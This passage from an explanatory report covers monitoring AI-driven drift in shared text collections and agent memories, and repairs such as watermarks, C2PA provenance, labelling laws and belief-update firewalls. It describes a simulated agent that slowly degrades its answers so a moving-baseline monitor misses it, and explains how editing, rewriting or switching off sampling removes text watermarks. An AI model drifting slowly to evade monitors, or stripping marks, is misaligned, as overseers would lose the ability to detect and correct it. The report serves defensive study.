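The CUSUM signals after 35 weeks, when the mean has moved less than a quarter of the way to the ordinary alarm line. This comparison overstates the CUSUM's advantage because these settings also produce more false alarms. A standard approximation, given in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), implies one false alarm about every 142 weeks when nothing has changed. A three-deviation alarm for movement in one direction produces one about every 741 weeks. Raising the CUSUM threshold to 8 makes the two rates almost equal and delays the signal only to week 41.

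Random noise narrows the gap between the two methods, because one unusual measurement can cross the ordinary alarm's three-deviation line early. If the weekly measurements have independent, normally distributed noise, the ordinary alarm has an even chance of sounding by about week 60, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 8 has a better than even chance by week 41.

Real measurements are rarely independent, since most of the text in a collection this week was also there last week. This can make false alarms more frequent, as can running many tests at once. With a separate CUSUM for each of 50 questions, even the stricter threshold would produce a false alarm on one of them about every 15 weeks.

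### When the baseline moves too

All of these figures assume that the normal average stays fixed. Many monitoring systems re-estimate it from recent data so that they do not treat every legitimate change as a fault. If the baseline is the average of the previous w weeks and the measure drifts by d a week, the gap between the two settles at:

gap = d × (w + 1) / 2

With a drift of 0.02 deviations a week and a 20-week baseline, the gap never exceeds 0.21 deviations. This is far below three deviations and also below the CUSUM's allowance of 0.25, so without noise neither alarm would ever sound. After 150 weeks the measure would have moved by three deviations, but every weekly check would have found it close to normal. A one-year baseline would widen the gap to 0.53, enough for the CUSUM to catch this drift but not one slightly less than half as fast.

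Helm and colleagues showed the same problem in their simulated agents. With a fixed baseline, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned normally. Most of these alarms disappeared with a moving baseline, which used the latest 200 steps. The researchers then made one agent replace more and more of its answers with a set phrase, until it did so 75% of the time. The chart with the moving baseline detected this change when it happened over 10 steps, but when it was spread over 800, the chart stayed mostly within its limits while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed lower.

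This was a simulated attack, but the same arithmetic applies to unintended drift. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and also catch every slow adversary. They have not proved this, and the monitors they define have no independent source of right answers. For the panel's questions whose answers don't change over time, a fixed baseline avoids most of the conflict between these two goals, because the agents have little legitimate reason to change a correct answer.

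A fixed baseline also has to come from a period when the system was working well. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had models track budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns of conversation. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. The main monitors averaged each measure over 20 turns, so most of the fall happened before the first average was complete. Measures of coherence fell much less than accuracy, and repeated answers became more alike. None of the alarms tested, including CUSUM, gave a reliable early warning. The models were small or older, but the result suggests that consistency should not be used as a substitute for accuracy.

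### Telling drift from justified updating

Slow drift can produce the same curve as a real change in the world. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, distinguishes revisions caused by new evidence from drift caused by a model's bias. Its Evidence Sensitivity Index is meant to capture this difference.

One way to detect drift in a shared collection is to look for dated evidence behind each change. If the date given for a dam's opening changes from 1926 to 1962, a newly found construction record would justify the change, but ten more pages repeating the new date would not. Changes in framing are harder to check. A monitor could give a model the old page and only the evidence published since, and ask whether that evidence justifies the new tone. However, the model may share the bias that caused the drift, so people would need to check a sample of its judgements.

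Stored information that has not changed also needs to be checked against its source. In an example from *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), an agent looks up a friend's payment address, sends money and saves the address. The correct address later changes, but the agent is not notified, so it reuses the saved one and pays a stranger. Checking the memory for internal consistency would not reveal the error, because the new address was never saved there. Only checking the contact list again would reveal it.

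*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the distance between the embedding of an agent's memory and that of a trusted reference record. Unlike a consistency check, this compares the memory with an outside source. But somebody has to keep the record current, and embedding distance is a poor way to detect a wrong digit in a date or an account number.

### What is already being monitored

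The longest-running measurements are of the web, in the Common Crawl studies by Visokay and colleagues and by Bestvater and colleagues at Pew. Neither study checks each snapshot against a fixed set of factual questions.

Pew's checks show why such data are better for tracking trends than for judging single pages. Its open detector and a commercial version of Pangram agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but both classified most pages as human-written, so much of this agreement would have occurred by chance. They scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both detectors still showed AI use rising over time.

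Dolezal and colleagues came closer to monitoring drift because they also tracked the content of pages, but their data end in May 2025. Wikipedia is well suited to a panel because it keeps earlier versions of its articles, which can serve as the frozen archive. Evidence about errors in Grokipedia and in AI translations on Wikipedia has come mainly from journalists and fact-checkers who looked at particular articles.

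Monitoring of agent memories is at an earlier stage. Li and colleagues measured Moltbook day by day, but only for its first weeks and after the fact. Helm and colleagues' charts also place each point using data from the whole run, so a live version would need a fixed reference period. A company that runs its own agents could start more simply, with a dated copy of the shared notes, a few dozen questions with known answers, and a CUSUM whose baseline nobody updates without recording a reason.

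## What can provenance records and other repairs do?

A provenance record can show where a document came from, which helps search engines and AI developers avoid treating a model's output as new human evidence. But ordinary copying often destroys the record, and even an intact one does not show that the document is accurate. Researchers have tested some repairs on single documents or small groups of agents, but there is no evidence yet that any of them slows drift across the public web.

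| Repair | Channels it could slow | Evidence so far | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks in AI text | Training, search | Works on long, unedited text | AI companies |
| Signed content records | Search, citation | Works for files, poorly for copied text | Publishers and software makers |
| Proof of human origin | Search, recommendation | Proposal | Platforms, and writers who give up privacy |
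| Archives of older text | Training | Keeping old data helped in small experiments | Non-profits and AI companies |
| Source graphs | Search, citation | Researchers have built them by hand; untested in ranking | Search companies |
| Ranking for source diversity | Search, recommendation | Old technique, untested against slow drift | Search companies |
| Access to original records | Shared notes | Worked on small puzzles | Companies that run agents |
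| Checks on belief updates | Shared notes | Prototype tested on deception and attacks | Companies that run agents |
| Limits on AI contributions | Search, training | In use on Wikipedia, effect on drift unknown | Volunteer editors |

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to pick a random list of favoured tokens, which covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary. The program makes those tokens slightly more likely to be chosen next, and it picks a new list for each token.

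Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many of a text's T tokens were on them. Call that count g. A text written without the key should score about γT, and the test measures how far g is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose each list covers half the vocabulary and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are on their lists. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

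The mark depends on the model having more than one likely word to choose from. If two words are equally likely, doubling the odds of one raises its chance from 50% to 67%. If a word has only a 0.1% chance, doubling its odds raises this to just 0.2%. Names, dates and quotations leave the model little choice, so they carry almost no mark, although they are often the details that most need tracing.

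Detection also depends on the text's length and how much it has been edited. The next table assumes that 65% of the tokens in unedited marked text are on their lists. A cutoff of 4 would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000.

| Passage | Expected z |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, unedited | 2.1 |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 4.2 |
| 200 tokens, one in five replaced | 2.7 |
| 200 tokens, second half written by a person | 2.1 |
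| 1,000 tokens, second half written by a person | 4.7 |

Replacing one token in five also damages the mark at the tokens that follow the replacements, because each list depends on the token before it. Only about 64% of the tokens keep both their own wording and their predecessor's. If a different model rewrites or summarises the whole passage, the mark will usually disappear.

### SynthID and the objection about word choice

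Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of favoured lists. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidate tokens and the key gives each a score of 0 or 1. The token with the higher score wins, and ties are settled at random. The real system runs several rounds with new scores.

Suppose "quick" and "fast" are equally likely. If the key scores "quick" 1 and "fast" 0, the model writes "quick" unless both of its draws are "fast", so the chance of "quick" is 75%. With the scores reversed, it is 25%, and with equal scores it is 50%. Averaged over all possible scores, "quick" still has a 50% chance.

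Google has open-sourced its text watermarking, SynthID, according to InfoQ (2026), and Anthropic is using a version of it for Claude, according to Information Age. The writer John Gruber objects to this in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), arguing that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. Anthropic had said the mark does not change the meaning, quality or readability of Claude's answers.

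The averaging argument and a live Google trial both support Anthropic's position. The trial compared watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. But the watermarking key normally stays the same from one answer to the next, so the same few words of context make the same next word more likely each time. This could make repeated answers to a question slightly more alike. In shared information, that small loss of variety may matter more than the quality of any single sentence.

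### Where a watermark would help

A company that holds a key can recognise its own model's text without anyone else's cooperation. It could remove marked pages from its training data, or give them less weight when its chatbot searches the web. This would target the loop behind RAG collapse, in which a model cites articles made from its own earlier answers. It would help less with other companies' text, which models also seem to favour.

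Companies could also use watermarks to estimate how much of a collection is marked text, even when many pages are too short or heavily edited to judge individually. If marked text has 65% of its tokens on their lists and unmarked text has 50%, a collection with 53% is about one-fifth marked text, since (53 − 50)/(65 − 50) is 20%. Editing would lower this estimate, and each company could measure only the share with its own watermark.

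Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot yet test for Claude's watermark because AI companies tightly control the detectors and keys. A test that finds no watermark also proves little, because the text may still be AI-written, as Southern (2026) explains in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*.

A positive result is also ambiguous. Anthropic warns that Claude's mark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). At the time, OpenAI's marking efforts were mainly for images and audio, so much of the web's AI text may have had no mark.

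The program that chooses each token also adds the watermark, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch that step off. Anthropic warns that even on its own service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably watermark its text when a user changes the temperature or similar settings.

Yu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that marks on individual documents do not fix retrieval collapse, because the problem is the combined effect of many synthetic pages on the ranking. A mark could still give a search company's ranker useful information, but the company would have to decide how to use it, and ranking every marked page lower would also make accurate ones harder to find.

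### Signed records and proof of human origin

A signed record attached to a file states where the file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It then uses a private key to sign the hash along with details such as the date and the tool that made the file. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

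If a newspaper signs an article that gives the wrong year for a dam's opening, the signature shows only that the newspaper published the mistake. The signature still helps with citation laundering, because readers can trace the error to one publisher instead of counting signed copies as separate sources.

A provenance record is easily lost. When someone copies a paragraph into an email, the record stays with the signed file. A summary has different words, so the original signature cannot verify it. The summariser could sign the new text and list the original as a source, but every later system would have to preserve that chain of records.

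C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption was uneven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Claude attaches C2PA records to supported files and uses a watermark for text. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, asked European officials to better protect both privacy and the chain of records. These aims can conflict because a document's detailed history may expose the people who worked on it.

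Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks too easy to evade, so they propose using C2PA-like standards to verify human origin instead. They also want search and recommendation systems to reward verified human work. However, a signature can show that a verified person published a text, but not that they wrote it. Someone could paste in a chatbot's answer and sign it.

Rewarding human origin could also disadvantage people who use AI to write in a second language, a use that Dolezal and colleagues themselves consider valuable. A platform could reduce this problem by treating proof of human origin as one signal among several. Nobody has shown that such a system would preserve variety, and it would put people who need anonymity at some disadvantage.

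### What the labelling laws cover

The European Union, China and California all have rules on marking AI content, but they treat text differently.

| Place | In force since | Covers text? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems from 2 December | Yes | AI providers mark output; publishers label some texts on public matters |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Yes | AI services add visible labels to some content and hidden labels to files; platforms check uploads |
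| California | August 2026 | No | Large AI providers mark images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool |

China's hidden labels are in a file's metadata, so copied text loses them, as it loses a C2PA record. California's AI Transparency Act does little about drift in written material because it doesn't cover text.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to make the text those systems generate detectable by software. Organisations that publish AI text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) specify that this review must include fact-checking, not just a spelling check.

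The exception for reviewed text is reasonable in terms of accuracy, since an AI draft that an expert has checked may be better than a human draft that no one has checked. New Grokipedia articles on public affairs seem to need a visible label, because Grok writes them and readers can only suggest corrections.

The marking rules protect human readers, so they leave gaps where agents read one another's work. The guidelines exempt messages between agents that no person sees, as well as source code and very short outputs. Some companies mark more text than the law requires. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide, including to text developers get through its programming interface, according to the United Nations University.

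The rules also do not require companies to mark text that their systems generated before 2 August 2026. Most AI text from the nearly four years between ChatGPT's release and that date will therefore stay unmarked, and developers who want to filter it out will still need detectors.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It requires two kinds of marking for most content but only a watermark for free-form text, on the grounds that such text "cannot transport metadata". Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens, even though watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts than in very long ones. They may limit use of the text detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

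Signatories must normally offer detection for free, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users. If they replace a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks, which matters to anyone tracking a collection over many years.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI does not appear on the European Commission's list, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the rules.

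Enforcement has only just begun. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that Poland's AI office started work on 28 October as the first fully formed national enforcement body. Officials were still drafting common technical standards for marking and detection when the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December.

### Archives of older text

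Developers can dilute the AI text in newer material by adding text archived before late 2022, which today's chatbots did not write. Suppose the archive contains no AI text and 35% of recent pages do. A developer who wants at most 10% AI text in the whole mixture could take up to about 29% of it from recent pages, since 10/35 is about 0.29.

An archive goes out of date, however. The wordfreq project measured how often people use words in many languages, until its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024 because AI text had polluted the web sources. The old data is still useful, but it no longer reflects changes in how people write.

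An old archive also contains spam, biased writing and machine translations. It is valuable because it is independent of later models and gives a fixed point for comparison. Non-profits such as the Internet Archive and Common Crawl already bear much of the cost of collecting and storing web pages. AI companies benefit from this work and could help pay for it.

### Counting sources once and ranking for variety

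A source graph shows which documents took a claim from which others. Suppose a news article reports that a dam cost twice its budget, and three AI-written pages repeat this. A fifth page, based on the construction accounts, reports that the dam met its budget. Counting pages favors the overrun four to one, but tracing them to their origins leaves one source on each side. A search system could then check which source has better evidence.

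Greenberg's study of 242 medical papers shows that researchers can trace claims in this way, but tracing them automatically across the web is much harder. Many writers copy without giving credit. Shared mistakes can reveal some of this copying, as misprints did in the physics citations, but a skilful rewrite may leave no such evidence.

Yu and colleagues propose using "provenance graphs" to flag fluent pages with few references before a search engine indexes them. They did not test the idea. AI systems can easily add references, some of which will not exist, so the search company would also have to check whether each one is real and supports the claim, which takes considerably more work than counting links.

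Ranking can also reduce repetition without a complete source graph. A method called maximal marginal relevance, from 1998, chooses pages one at a time and penalises those that resemble a page it has already chosen. With one possible choice of weights:

score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × similarity to the closest chosen page

Suppose the first result is already in place. A near-copy of it has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95, so it scores 0.33. A less relevant page with new material has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.20, so it scores 0.43 and gets the next place.

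This would make it harder for several rewrites of one page to fill a model's input, but some pages are unusual because they are wrong. Penalising a shared origin would be safer than penalising agreement, since two independent investigations that reach the same conclusion should both count. Yu and colleagues propose ranking on relevance, accuracy and provenance together, which would also help, but this too is untested.

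Search companies would pay for the extra computing and might lose clicks if users prefer the familiar results. Changing the examples used to train rankers is cheaper and has better evidence. Huang and colleagues reduced rankers' bias towards AI text this way, and a company could do the same the next time it retrains its ranker.

### Rules for what agents write

A company that runs all the agents that use a shared memory can decide who may write to it and what each entry must contain. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed formats for passing work between agents, so that software can check and log each handover. They also recommend that agents treat the output of outside tools as untrusted and set aside anything in it that looks like an instruction.

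On the open internet, no single company can impose such rules. Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers sign their tools and that the operators of tool directories let agents verify the signatures. Agents increasingly use tools that other agents helped to write. Among servers that offer tools to agents, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to work by the UK's AI Security Institute cited in the report. A signature would identify a tool's publisher but not show that the tool gives correct answers.

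A fixed format alone may do little to reduce drift. In Liu's puzzle experiments, asking agents to keep a structured ledger made little difference, while access to the full record of earlier rounds helped a lot. This suggests keeping original observations in a log that agents cannot edit, and linking each conclusion in the shared notes to the log entries it is based on.

The main objection is the amount of reading required. If eight agents work in turn and each rereads every earlier round, they read 28 rounds in total, compared with seven if each reads only the one before. For 100 agents, the totals are 4,950 and 99. A team could reduce this by having agents reread the log only when they want to change an important conclusion, but Liu's results do not show how much of the benefit would remain.

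### Checking changes in belief

The Li and colleagues who define belief as a stored commitment have proposed software that checks each change before an agent saves it. The October 2026 proposal records five things for every belief:

- how strongly the agent holds it
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence behind it
- the reliability of the source
- how vulnerable it is to manipulation

A "cognitive firewall" then limits or rejects large changes that have little evidence and seem to exploit a vulnerability. A separate gate reduces the influence of other agents when their agreement seems coordinated, lacks evidence, or comes from related sources. For example, if group opinion would raise an agent's confidence by 20 percentage points and the gate is set to 0.1, confidence rises by only 2 points.

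The researchers tested a prototype on 1,013 examples of deception involving text and images. Another model judged 67.9% of the direct answers unsafe, compared with 8.2% with the firewall. The firewall wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attack cases targeting agents' tools and memory, agents without the firewall chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time. The firewall stopped all of these choices and still allowed every safe tool.

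These results are promising for security but give little evidence about slow drift, because both tests involved deliberate deception or attacks. A check for large, poorly supported changes could also let each small step of drift through. Comparing every new version with the original evidence, as well as the previous version, would make this less likely. The gate for related sources is probably more useful for a commons, because it could stop repetition from counting as new support.

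Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a system adds complexity and could block valid changes. It could also threaten privacy if a company used it to infer which users are easiest to persuade. They would use it mainly where evidence is uncertain and accountability matters, and check only the agents and documents involved in a given change. The company running the agents would pay for the extra computing and for people to review disputed cases.

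### Wikipedia's limits on AI text

Wikipedia relies more on editorial rules than on technical marks. In August 2025, its English edition began allowing administrators to delete an article without the usual discussion if it had clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. Such signs include nonexistent references and phrases a chatbot addressed to its user. The project has since banned nearly all AI-assisted contributions.

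The rules could weaken several loops at once, because search engines, chatbots and training programs all use Wikipedia. But they also discourage careful people who use AI to translate articles or improve their English. Supporters can point to the smaller language editions, where uncorrected machine translations have piled up.

No controlled study has measured how much these rules slow drift. Editors cannot identify every AI-assisted contribution. Enforcement also depends on volunteers, who spend far longer checking a doubtful article than a contributor spends generating one, and smaller editions have fewer volunteers.
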